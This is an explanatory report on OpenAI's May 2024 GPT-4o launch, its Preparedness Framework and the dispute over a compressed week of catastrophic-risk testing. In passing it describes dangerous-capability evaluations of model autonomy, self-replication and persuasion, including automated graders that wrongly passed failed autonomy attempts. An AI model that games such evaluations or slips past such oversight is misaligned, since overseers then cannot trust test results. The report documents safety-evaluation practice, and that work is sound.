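# OpenAI's May 2024 GPT-4o Launch and the Dispute over Its Preparedness Testing

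## GPT-4o and the testing rules OpenAI had set itself

GPT-4o is an artificial intelligence model that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni". OpenAI trained a single neural network to accept text, images, audio and video and to produce text, images and audio. ChatGPT's older voice feature had used three models in sequence, one to turn speech into text, one to write a reply, and one to read the reply aloud. When GPT-4 wrote the reply, this process took 5.4 seconds on average, and it lost tone of voice and background noise. GPT-4o answered speech in about a third of a second, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024).

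GPT-4o only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, in written English and code, but it did better in other languages and with images and sound. It ran twice as fast at half the price for developers, and OpenAI opened it to free ChatGPT users. On launch day in May, OpenAI released only text and image input with text output. The voice features it had announced were to follow over the coming weeks and months, because audio posed new risks that the company still had to work on.

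The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI had made one set of promises to the White House in July 2023 and a far more detailed set in a document of its own that December.

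### The White House commitments

In July 2023, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Two of the eight are relevant to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces both in full. The companies agreed to red-team all major public releases of new models, which means having people attack or probe a model to find harmful behaviour. They would draw on independent experts and give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. They also agreed to publish a report on every significant new release, including the safety evaluations they had run, as far as they could responsibly disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing.

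Neither commitment set a minimum length of testing or a deadline for the report. Both applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the scope clause listed GPT-4 among the examples of that frontier. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

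It is unclear whether GPT-4o falls under either wording. It equals GPT-4 Turbo in English and code and beats it in sound and vision, so it might count as more powerful overall or as a cheaper, more versatile equal. OpenAI did not use this ambiguity to argue that the commitments did not apply, and its own statements would make that hard to argue. It said in the launch announcement that it had evaluated GPT-4o "in line with our voluntary commitments", and its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that it had run extensive internal and external tests in order to comply.

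Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether the signatories had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83.3%, against an average of about 53%. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. The result gives OpenAI only limited support in this dispute, because a company earned a point whenever its own documents showed that it had taken a given step. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, and they gave the point even if the company had also acted against the commitment. A week of red teaming would have scored the same as six months. The researchers also criticised the commitments for their vague wording and for lacking any mechanism to monitor them.

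### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a 27-page document dated 18 December 2023, sets out the detailed promises. OpenAI described it as another way of meeting the White House commitments, and GPT-4o was the first major release to which it applied.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could kill or severely injure many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other parts of the company's safety work cover bias, false answers and everyday misuse. The framework tracks four categories of risk: cybersecurity (help with breaking into or disrupting computer systems); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion (the ability to change what people believe or do); and model autonomy (the ability to act without human direction, up to a model copying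 or improving itself).

OpenAI rates each model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. Low means roughly that the model adds little to what people can already do with a textbook or a search engine. Critical covers the worst cases OpenAI could imagine, such as a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software without human help. Launch decisions depend on the boundary between medium and high.

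| Tracked category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes operators much more productive at key hacking tasks, for example by more than halving the time they need | Develops high-value attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries them out from a detailed plan |
| CBRN | Helps existing experts to create a known threat | Helps people with basic training to create a threat, or an expert to develop a novel one |
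| Persuasion | Matches typical human-written content | Matches a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks on small projects | Completes open-ended machine learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

OpenAI rates a model twice in every category. The pre-mitigation level describes the model without safeguards and guides how well the company must protect it from theft. The post-mitigation level describes the model with safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who can use it. OpenAI may deploy a model only if its post-mitigation level is medium or below in every category, and may continue developing it only if that level is high or below. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and the board may reverse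 it.

The rule is firm, but the measurements it depends on were less settled. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative", expected to refine them, and did not fix the tests. The framework contains a sample scorecard with sample evaluations. In one, biologists with doctorates work on a dangerous task with either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model, and the evaluators compare how well they do. OpenAI printed "X%" in place of the results. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023, described the framework as clearly underspecified because all the evaluations were "illustrative" and OpenAI had not yet launched a real scorecard. When GPT-4o arrived, the Preparedness team, which designs and runs the evaluations, therefore had to decide what would count as a test as well as carry it out.

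### How often OpenAI had to test

OpenAI published the framework together with a summary web page, and the two differ in wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), a commentary from the same month, quoted the web page, where OpenAI promised to "evaluate all our frontier models, including at every 2x effective compute increase". The framework's version is broader and looser. OpenAI would run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred.

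Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Effective compute adjusts that amount for improvements in method. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the calculation, then every unit they spend is worth two of the old ones:

effective compute = compute spent × gain in efficiency over the older method

In an early use of the idea, OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) put the growth in effective compute for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 at 7.5 million times. The computing power used in those experiments grew 300,000-fold, and better methods account for the remaining factor of 25. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a company that repeated a training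 run on the same hardware eight months later, using up-to-date methods, would double its effective compute.

Suppose the last model a company tested took 100 units of compute. Its next model trains for 300 units using methods that are twice as efficient, so it ends at 600 units of effective compute. Counting from the tested model, the doublings fall at 200 and 400 units of effective compute, which the run reaches after 100 and 200 units of actual compute. It never reaches the next doubling, at 800. The doubling clause therefore requires a test one third of the way through training and another at two thirds. It requires no test during the last third or for later adjustments that use little compute, however much they change the model's behaviour.

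A doubling of effective compute is also harder to establish than a doubling of raw compute, because anyone who calculates effective compute must first choose a measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. The choice can greatly affect the result. GPT-4o scored only slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo in English and code but was much better at handling speech. OpenAI did not define effective compute in the framework or name a measure, and it gave no compute figure for GPT-4o in the launch announcement. An outsider therefore cannot work out from these documents how many tests the clause required.

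Even so, the interval was strict by the standards of the time. Mowshowitz welcomed it and noted that Anthropic, a rival developer, had committed to testing only at every fourfold increase. The broader requirement to test "as often as needed" also fills part of the gap in the worked example, since a notable change in the last third of training would call for a new test regardless of the compute count. But only testing can reveal such a change, so if the Preparedness team ran too few evaluations and missed one, it would have fallen short of the standard without knowing it.

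### Misuse versions, scorecard and audits

OpenAI also promised to test more than the model it planned to sell. For pre-mitigation ratings, it would run the evaluations on the base model with well-crafted prompts and on versions fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. OpenAI said it aimed to rate the "worst known case", and a version trained to help with hacking better shows what a determined attacker could extract than a polite assistant does.

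This duty probably affects a timetable more than any of the others. Fine-tuning can't start until the model exists, and each kind of misuse needs its own fine-tuned version. Mowshowitz remarked that drawing out a model's full potential at each doubling would be neither fast nor cheap. He added that no small team could elicit everything the internet would find after release, and that OpenAI should set its thresholds with this in mind. The framework contains no guidance on how much effort is enough, and either an afternoon or a month of fine-tuning would produce a fine-tuned version.

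The results feed into the scorecard. OpenAI committed to maintaining a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)" scorecard that shows pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk in each category. There has been some argument over whether this scorecard must be public. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* (2024), held that it must, and that it must show the level for each category. His reading is the better one, although the clause doesn't include the word "public". OpenAI described the scorecard as one of the three sections of the framework, which it had published on its website, and wrote that in this section it "will indicate our current assessments". If the scorecard were only for internal use, that section would always be empty.

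Each month, the Preparedness team must send the reports behind the scorecard to the Safety Advisory Group (the internal body that reviews results and advises the company's leaders), the leadership and the board. OpenAI promised to make such reports visible to the board and within the company, but made no comparable promise to the public. In 2023, Mowshowitz wrote that a commitment to publish the reports would be even better.

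The framework's wording is weakest on outside checks. Qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods, "at a cadence specified by the SAG" (the Safety Advisory Group) or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for it. The group could schedule audits for every model or only every third year. In one example scenario, OpenAI also made an audit conditional on finding qualified and effective auditors. The framework sets no risk level at which an audit becomes compulsory, and it mentions biologists with doctorates only in its sample scorecard. The Post, however, described it as calling for both third-party auditors and such biologists if the risks were high enough.

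### What the text leaves open

The framework sets no minimum number of days for testing a model or for the Safety Advisory Group to study the results. It does set intervals for other activities. The Preparedness team reports monthly, although the leadership, the board or the group's chair may change that. The group's membership rotates yearly. Safety drills, in which staff rehearse emergencies, should take place at least once a year. OpenAI wanted the drills partly as a stress test "against the pressures of our business or our culture".

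A fixed testing period would have been a crude rule, since an automated test can finish long before a trial with human participants. The framework instead implies a minimum, which is the time it takes to build the misuse versions, run the evaluations before and after safeguards, update the scorecard and put the case to the advisers. If OpenAI did all of that properly in a week, a week was enough under the text. The gap remained in the version that replaced the beta. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of that later version, found that it does not guarantee the time, resources or independence that an evaluation needs.

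The text is also unclear about which version of a model OpenAI must test. Companies save checkpoints, copies of a model from partway through training, and keep adjusting the model until shortly before release. The beta framework arguably requires OpenAI to test the final version. It allows OpenAI to deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below, which excludes a model without a score, and it requires evaluations to continue "after training". But nothing in the framework explicitly stops OpenAI from applying a late checkpoint's score to a slightly different release. OpenAI has to catch non-trivial changes, so a company that considered the last changes trivial could believe it had complied.

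The first reading seems closer to what OpenAI meant, because in its example scenarios, evaluations continue through the rest of development until the company clears the model for release. This is an inference, since the beta does not say plainly that every covered model goes through the automated evaluations before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, states this requirement explicitly.

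The beta framework sets no deadline for publication. "Frequently updated" implies that a scorecard exists and is reasonably current, but not that it must appear on launch day. The White House commitment to report on significant releases has no deadline either. A company could publish months after a launch and claim to have kept both promises, though calling the scorecard "maintained" would become harder with each month.

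### Which complaints could be breaches

The complaint best supported by the framework's text is about the scorecard. At launch OpenAI said that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category, and it gave the level for each category only later. Stein-Perlman called this a failure to follow the framework. If the scorecard had to be public, he was right until OpenAI published the breakdown, because the clause requires a level for each category, not just an upper bound across all four. OpenAI's best defence is that the framework gives no date for publication. That defence is stronger for the detailed results, which the company had not clearly promised to publish under the framework, than for the scorecard, which is only eight words in a table.

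OpenAI would also have broken a specific promise if it had passed a doubling of effective compute without an evaluation, or rated GPT-4o without building versions for misuse. By its own account, it did neither. OpenAI stated in the launch announcement that it had run automated and human evaluations throughout training, tested the model with and without safeguards, and used custom fine-tuning. The announcement does not give the dates of those evaluations or the checkpoints they covered, so readers have to take the statement on trust. Releasing a final version that nobody had evaluated would probably be a breach as well, subject to the doubt about checkpoints. The absence of an outside audit before launch would be a breach only if the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or the board had called for one.

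The widely reported complaint that a week was too short is harder to tie to a specific rule, because OpenAI's rules set no minimum number of days for testing. To establish a breach, a critic would have to show that haste caused the testers to omit something on the list, or to do it too superficially to catch a meaningful change in capability. The length of the testing period is only indirect evidence of the tests' quality.

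The same complaint is much stronger when measured against the framework's purpose. OpenAI wrote that safety requires "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". A company that sets the launch date first and fits the evaluations into the remaining days has at least put the schedule ahead of that determination, even if it runs every test and all the results are reassuring. Mowshowitz had warned five months before the launch that the framework depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit, and that the company could easily satisfy the requirements by treating them as boxes to tick. Employees who objected to the pace of testing in May 2024 could be right about the spirit of the rules even if they could not identify a clause that OpenAI had broken.

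## What staff and reporters said about the week of testing

Three news organisations reconstructed the weeks before the GPT-4o launch from interviews with people at OpenAI. The Washington Post published first, in July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted its article. *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (Seetharaman, 2024) appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 27 September, and *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) appeared in Fortune on 1 October. The Post's article is about the testing itself, while the other two are about the resignation of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that September and have only a few paragraphs each on the launch.

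In all three accounts, staff could not move the launch date, and the safety tests had to fit in before it. The accounts differ on how long the tests took and whether the testers finished them.

| | Washington Post | Wall Street Journal | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the final tests | One week | Nine days | Nine days |
| State of the tests at launch | Complete, according to a representative of the Preparedness team | Initial results from incomplete data, with no time to double-check | "Not entirely concluded or verified" |
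| Reason for the date | OpenAI's leaders set it; no motive given | To get ahead of Google's conference | To get ahead of Google's conference |
| Objections before launch | Employees complained | Not mentioned | Safety teams pleaded for more time and Murati refused |
| People interviewed about the launch | Three anonymous sources, an anonymous Preparedness representative and a named spokesperson | Current and former employees and people close to the company, number not given | Current and former employees and people familiar with the company, number not given |

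### From April to launch day

OpenAI had been testing versions of GPT-4o for some time before the disputed week. According to its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety testing, the company ran Preparedness evaluations throughout training and then "a final sweep before model launch". Outside red teamers began testing early checkpoints at the beginning of March. The week that staff complained about was almost certainly the final sweep.

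Most of what is known about the preparations comes from the Preparedness representative who spoke to the Post. He realised that time would be tight and raised the matter in April with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed on a fallback plan that did not change the launch date. If the final evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

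A few weeks before the launch, the team began what the representative called "dry runs". The aim was to have "all systems go the moment we have the model", which helps explain why testing time was so short. The testers were still waiting for the version they were to test, and the launch date did not move, so every day the developers spent on the model left one less day for testing. Rehearsals can get the set-up work done before that period, but they can't shorten the tests themselves or the time it takes to understand a surprising result.

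The team also scheduled human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, whose job was to catch what the testers had missed, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the launch. One of the Post's anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had already tested earlier versions, so "before testing" presumably means before the final round.

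The party is the best-known detail of the episode, but it is weak evidence that managers would have ignored a bad result. OpenAI could have canceled it, and under the fallback plan the company expected to have some version of GPT-4o to launch anyway. The invitation is better evidence of what employees could infer about priorities, because anyone invited before the final tests started had good reason to think that management regarded the launch as settled.

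The workload seems to have grown while the date stayed fixed. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI asked researchers to do more comprehensive safety testing than it had first planned, and gave them nine days for it. She did not report who asked for the extra tests or what they were. The request suggests that OpenAI wanted the testing to be more than a formality, but it also added work in May to a timetable that had already looked tight in April.

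Kahn and colleagues and Seetharaman both reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days. Nine such days come to 180 hours, the equivalent of four and a half 40-hour weeks. Hardly anyone could keep that up, so the figure probably describes the worst days. Long hours allow staff to run more tests, but they are a poor substitute for having someone rested review the results, and Seetharaman reported that the staff had no time to double-check their work.

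One of Fortune's sources said that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time and that she told them the timing could not change. She had sometimes taken their side before, delaying releases over the objections of the commercial teams. Seetharaman also reported that she had repeatedly held back products, including search and voice interaction, because she thought they weren't ready. Given that record, she probably cared about readiness. It is unclear from either article whether she had no power to move this date or accepted the reasons for it. On Monday 13 May she presented GPT-4o herself in a live webcast.

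### The Google deadline

Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O, opened on Tuesday 14 May. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew Google would use the conference to introduce many AI features and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's, and that OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from those announcements. Seetharaman gave the same motive. Outsiders could also see the contest at the time. Newcomer's *OpenAI & Google Square Off… Anthropic Nabs Instagram Co-Founder*, a newsletter from that week, described the two events as "head-to-head demo days".

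A deadline set to beat a rival's announcement is much harder to extend than an ordinary one. Delaying an ordinary launch by a week loses the company a week of sales, while even a two-day delay defeats the purpose of announcing the day before a rival. Another week would have extended testing from nine days to sixteen, but it would also have put the launch after Google's conference.

OpenAI denied the account, telling Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release timelines. That is hard to reconcile with the July Post report, in which the company's own Preparedness representative acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". If readiness alone had set the date, the testers could have had another week if they had asked for it. The claim about Google rests on anonymous sources, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing mid-May. But two news organisations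 reported the same motive, and the launch fell on the day before the conference.

The timing of Google's conference explains why OpenAI held its event on 13 May, but not why it released the model the same day. OpenAI demonstrated voice features at the event without releasing them. It could have done the same with the text version, still gotten the publicity, and opened the model to users when the testers had finished.

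### One week or nine days

The small disagreement over how long the testing lasted may only reflect how people counted the days. The nine days before the launch ran from Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May, one working week with a weekend at each end, so someone who worked through them could call the period a week or nine days. Alternatively, the testers may have had the model for nine days and spent seven running evaluations and two on analysis and review.

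A more serious question is whether the tests were finished. A line that OpenAI added to its launch page only in late July bears on this. As quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, the line is labeled "Updated May 8, 2024" and rates GPT-4o at medium risk overall, both before and after safeguards. If the label is accurate, OpenAI had a rating five days before the launch.

None of the three press accounts gives start or end dates, so where 8 May fell relative to the testing is inferred here from the calendar and the two reported lengths. There are two cases to work through, one in which testing ended with the rating and one in which it continued until the day before the launch.

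| Assumption | Testing period | Position of 8 May | Full days between the end of testing and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, ending with the rating | Thursday 2 May to Wednesday 8 May | Last day | Four |
| Nine days, ending with the rating | Tuesday 30 April to Wednesday 8 May | Last day | Four |
| One week, ending on the eve of launch | Monday 6 May to Sunday 12 May | Day three of seven | None |
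| Nine days, ending on the eve of launch | Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May | Day five of nine | None |

An 8 May end to testing would fit the Preparedness representative's account well. He told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had from Thursday to Sunday to review the results, which matches the warning about limited time. The other two accounts are harder to reconcile with that date. Staff with four days left before the launch could presumably have double-checked something, and Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing when it launched.

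If testing went on until 12 May, OpenAI may have rated the model partway through. That would fit both Seetharaman's mention of "initial results, based on incomplete data" and Fortune's of a "preliminary assessment" that the model was safe to launch. It would also mean that OpenAI reached its medium rating after three to five days of the final round, with more results to come. The representative's claim that a week was enough to complete the tests would then be harder to accept, unless he meant that the team finished its list by the last evening.

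The accounts can also be partly reconciled. The team might have run every planned test by 8 May but not managed to verify the results. That would be consistent with "not entirely concluded or verified" and with the complaint about double-checking, but it would not explain the "incomplete data".

The dates make it slightly more likely that testing continued past 8 May, because that reading fits more of what the Journal and Fortune reported and needs only a loose interpretation of what the representative said. But OpenAI wrote in the same entry that it regularly evaluates its models and updates their scorecards, so the date might belong to an earlier version of GPT-4o, possibly the one held ready as the fallback, and in that case it wouldn't be evidence about the final week. The line also appeared more than two months after its date, so outsiders can't confirm that anyone wrote down a rating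 on 8 May.

The date testing began also affects how early OpenAI must have sent the party invitations. If testing began on 30 April or 2 May, the invitations went out at least eleven days before the launch. If it began on 4 or 6 May, they could have gone out as late as the week before the launch, when most companies would have been planning an event anyway.

### How good the sources are

Every insider who described the tests did so anonymously. The Post's three sources feared retaliation, and everyone who spoke to Fortune feared breaking the nondisclosure clauses in their employment or exit agreements. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, was the only named person to speak for the company about the launch.

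The Preparedness representative gave the most valuable account. He was defending the work of his own team, which ran the evaluations, so he had good reason to make the process look orderly. He still confirmed that the evaluations took place within a single week, and said the approach was "just not the best way to do it". The critics also described a one-week timeline, so that fact is about as secure as anonymous reporting can make it. Unlike the critics, he did not think the haste had damaged the tests.

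The evidence for the Journal's additions is harder to judge. Seetharaman interviewed current and former employees and people close to the company, but she did not say who told her about the nine days, the 20-hour days or the incomplete data, so readers can't tell how many sources she had for each. An OpenAI spokeswoman declined to respond to most of the article's specific points and said the company disagreed with its characterisations.

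Fortune was more precise about who said what, which makes some of its claims look less well supported. One source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Another described the nine days, the long hours, and the pleas to Murati for more time. Fortune also said that multiple sources had independently confirmed aspects of the timeline that the Journal had already reported, but it did not specify which aspects. The Journal had not reported Murati's refusal, so the confirmation can't cover it, and that claim appears to depend on a single person. Murati's spokesperson disputed that such pressure had led to her resignation, but Fortune printed no response from her about the request for more time.

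The two articles, published four days apart, also may not confirm each other independently, because the same unhappy employee may have spoken to both publications. Reporters who promise anonymity can't compare their lists of sources to check. Later coverage repeated the claims without adding new witnesses. For example, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) repeated the nine-day figure in Fortune three weeks later and attributed it to sources familiar with the situation.

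The claim that testing was compressed is well established, because OpenAI's own side conceded it. Two publications and the timing of the launch support the claim that OpenAI wanted to beat Google. The same publications support the claim that the tests were unfinished, but the Preparedness representative contradicted it. Murati's refusal is plausible but has the least evidence.

Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully. The GPT-4o tests support his point, at least on the facts, because outsiders have to infer basic information, such as the day testing started, from leaks and a date on a web page.

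### What the employees objected to

Many of the staff who complained expected GPT-4o to pass its tests for catastrophic risk, the Post reported, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new testing protocol as an afterthought. Their expectation was reasonable, since GPT-4o was not much better at text and code than GPT-4 Turbo, which the public was already using.

One could argue from this that the haste did little harm. If nearly everyone expects a model to pass, a long test will usually reach the same result as a short one, and the extra weeks add little safety. OpenAI had also tested earlier versions, so the final round checked what had changed since then.

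But a test is meant to find out when expectations are wrong. A team that is confident of the answer and short of time is also likely to accept a reassuring result without checking it for mistakes. This may have happened with persuasion. The Journal and Fortune both reported that a later analysis put GPT-4o above OpenAI's own limit in that category, though OpenAI blamed the higher score on a flaw in the method. Some employees told Seetharaman that with more time they could have dealt with the problem before the model reached users. Even if OpenAI was right about the flaw, more time before the launch would have helped staff find it.

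Precedent also mattered, because GPT-4o was the framework's first major test and a relatively easy one. If OpenAI set the testing period to fit the launch date when little seemed to be at stake, employees had reason to doubt that it would act differently with a more dangerous model and more money to be made. The Preparedness representative did not share their view of the results, but he drew a similar lesson about the process. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he told the Post.

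### Leike, Saunders and the open letter

Accounts of the launch often mention three public criticisms of OpenAI from the first half of 2024. These criticisms help explain why employees distrusted the company, but they are not testimony about the GPT-4o tests.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned within days of the launch. On 17 May he wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In the passages that the Post and the Journal quoted, he did not mention GPT-4o or its tests, though he may well have had the launch in mind. He wrote that the neglect had gone on "over the past years" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". His team worked on controlling future systems far more capable than GPT-4o, and a different team was responsible for the Preparedness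 evaluations.

Sutskever's departure is even less informative about the tests. OpenAI announced it on 14 May, the day after the launch, but he had been absent from the company since the previous November, when he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

William Saunders, a former research engineer, recalled in a podcast interview that OpenAI had repeatedly rushed its safety work to ship products on schedule, and he called that work "not very solid". The Post's sources alleged almost exactly the same thing about GPT-4o. But Saunders had resigned in February 2024, about three months before the final tests, so he could not have seen them. His remarks suggest that the problem was older than this launch and make the later allegations easier to believe, though they can't confirm that it happened again in May.

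The same caution applies to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, before the final round of testing. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that of about 30 staff who had worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI, only about 16 remained by August. He thought OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who focused on safety and preparedness. He was describing the company's direction rather than the testing itself.

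In June 2024 several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their workers from confidentiality agreements, so that they could warn regulators and the public about risks. The Post called the letter "cryptic" and discussed it alongside the GPT-4o tests. The New York Times, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the insiders were objecting to "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". As the Post described it, the signatories were demanding the right to speak, so their signatures are not evidence that they witnessed a rushed test. Fortune's sources cited similar agreements when they asked for anonymity, and such agreements are one reason the evidence about that week is so hard to check.

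### Later accounts

More recent accounts of OpenAI focus mainly on the wider conflict. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reconstructs the struggles between safety researchers and product teams across the company's history, according to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki.

Murati, who took part in the April talks and reportedly refused the request for more time, could clear up much of the disagreement. In May 2026 a court heard her recorded testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) was about Altman, who she said had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her. If he dealt with her this way in the spring of 2024, it could help explain why an executive known for delaying launches let this one go ahead, but she does not make that connection in the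 reported testimony.

Safety procedures came up at the trial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. That incident involved an earlier model and predated the Preparedness Framework. It lends some support to Saunders's claim of a pattern, but doesn't support any particular account of what happened between 30 April and 13 May 2024.

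## OpenAI's case that no corners were cut

OpenAI answered the employees' complaints in pieces. Lindsey Held and the anonymous Preparedness representative spoke to the Washington Post in July 2024, and OpenAI added details in its system card that August. Together their statements form an argument with six premises:

1. OpenAI ran every test that its rules required. "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]," the representative said.
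2. One week was enough to complete them.
3. OpenAI had already tested earlier versions throughout the model's training.
4. One of those earlier versions stood ready to launch if the final tests turned up anything alarming.
5. OpenAI held back some audio and video features, in Held's words "initially to continue our safety work".
6. Outside experts had been probing the model for months.

The conclusion is Held's, that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

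The public record supports some of these premises better than others. Voice was visibly missing from the May release, and OpenAI has described the outside experts' work in enough detail that there is little reason to doubt it happened. Outsiders can't check the tests of earlier versions or the fallback plan, because the only evidence for them comes from OpenAI and its staff. Press accounts contradict the claim that the team completed its tests in a week. Whether OpenAI ran every required test depends on what "required" means, since its framework never set a fixed list of tests.

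### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI's side admitted that the launch was stressful, the timing was "squeezed" and the method was not the best. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, and the representative said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

The conclusion can be true despite these concessions, because a team can do all the work it should in a stressful rush. But they weaken the claim that a week was enough, since companies rarely promise more time for a process that already had enough. The team probably finished its planned work with no time to spare, and would have struggled to investigate a surprising result.

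The representative also told the Post that his team had the full support of top executives. That support evidently included the fallback plan and money for human evaluators, but not a later launch date.

OpenAI also defended itself to Congress. A group of senators wrote to Sam Altman that July with questions about security testing, whistleblowers and the company's public promises, and asked for answers by 13 August, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as NDTV reported. Kwon could have meant this statement of intent sincerely whatever happened in May. OpenAI addressed GPT-4o specifically in October, when it told Kahn and colleagues that it had "followed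 a deliberate and empirical safety process" for the model.

### Running, finishing and checking a test

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three stages of testing as one. A team has run a test once the model has attempted the tasks. It has finished the test once it has scored all the answers and used the scores to assign a risk level. Someone then has to check the result, for example by repeating the test or reading what the model did.

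OpenAI gives an example of why the last stage matters. In the tests of model autonomy, GPT-4o had to do tasks such as setting up another AI model on a rented server. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but staff who read them found that GPT-4o had failed. In one, it had started the right type of web server but ignored the instruction to generate text from the other model.

That error made GPT-4o look more capable than it was. The opposite error, in which a faulty tool makes a capable model fail, is more dangerous and harder to notice, because everyone expected a low score.

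The representative's statement that the team completed its tests contradicts the Fortune and Journal accounts on that point. The two sides don't clearly disagree about whether anyone double-checked the results, since the representative never told the Post that anyone had.

The system card describes internal and external checks. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI appoints, reviewed the results and recommended the risk levels. OpenAI gives no date for this, and the Preparedness team had warned the group that it would have little time. Outside the company, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version. Neither tested how well the model persuades people or helps with biological weapons. Stein-Perlman called these assessments "better than nothing"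 and wrote that testing before deployment would have been much better.

OpenAI can fairly reply that its framework did not require an outside audit before this launch, and that neither group found a dangerous ability it had missed. But a check made after the decision to launch could not have informed that decision. OpenAI presented the card and its scorecard as an "end-to-end safety assessment", and the card combines work from before and after 13 May without dating most of it.

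### Did the team run every required test?

The Preparedness team chose which tests were required, so it could hardly fail to run them. It matters more whether those tests covered the four tracked categories. For one category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, OpenAI describes only biological tests. In its sample scorecard of December 2023, OpenAI had imagined comparing experts with and without a GPT model for all four kinds of threat.

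OpenAI had labelled that scorecard illustrative, so the omission doesn't prove a breach. The company may have considered biology the most urgent danger, or it may have run chemical and nuclear tests and kept them private. The published evidence doesn't show that the testing was complete.

### Was a week enough?

A week is plausibly enough time for the automated tests. The hacking evaluation had 172 tasks with ten attempts at each, and computers can run many of those 1,720 attempts at once. The team had also rehearsed.

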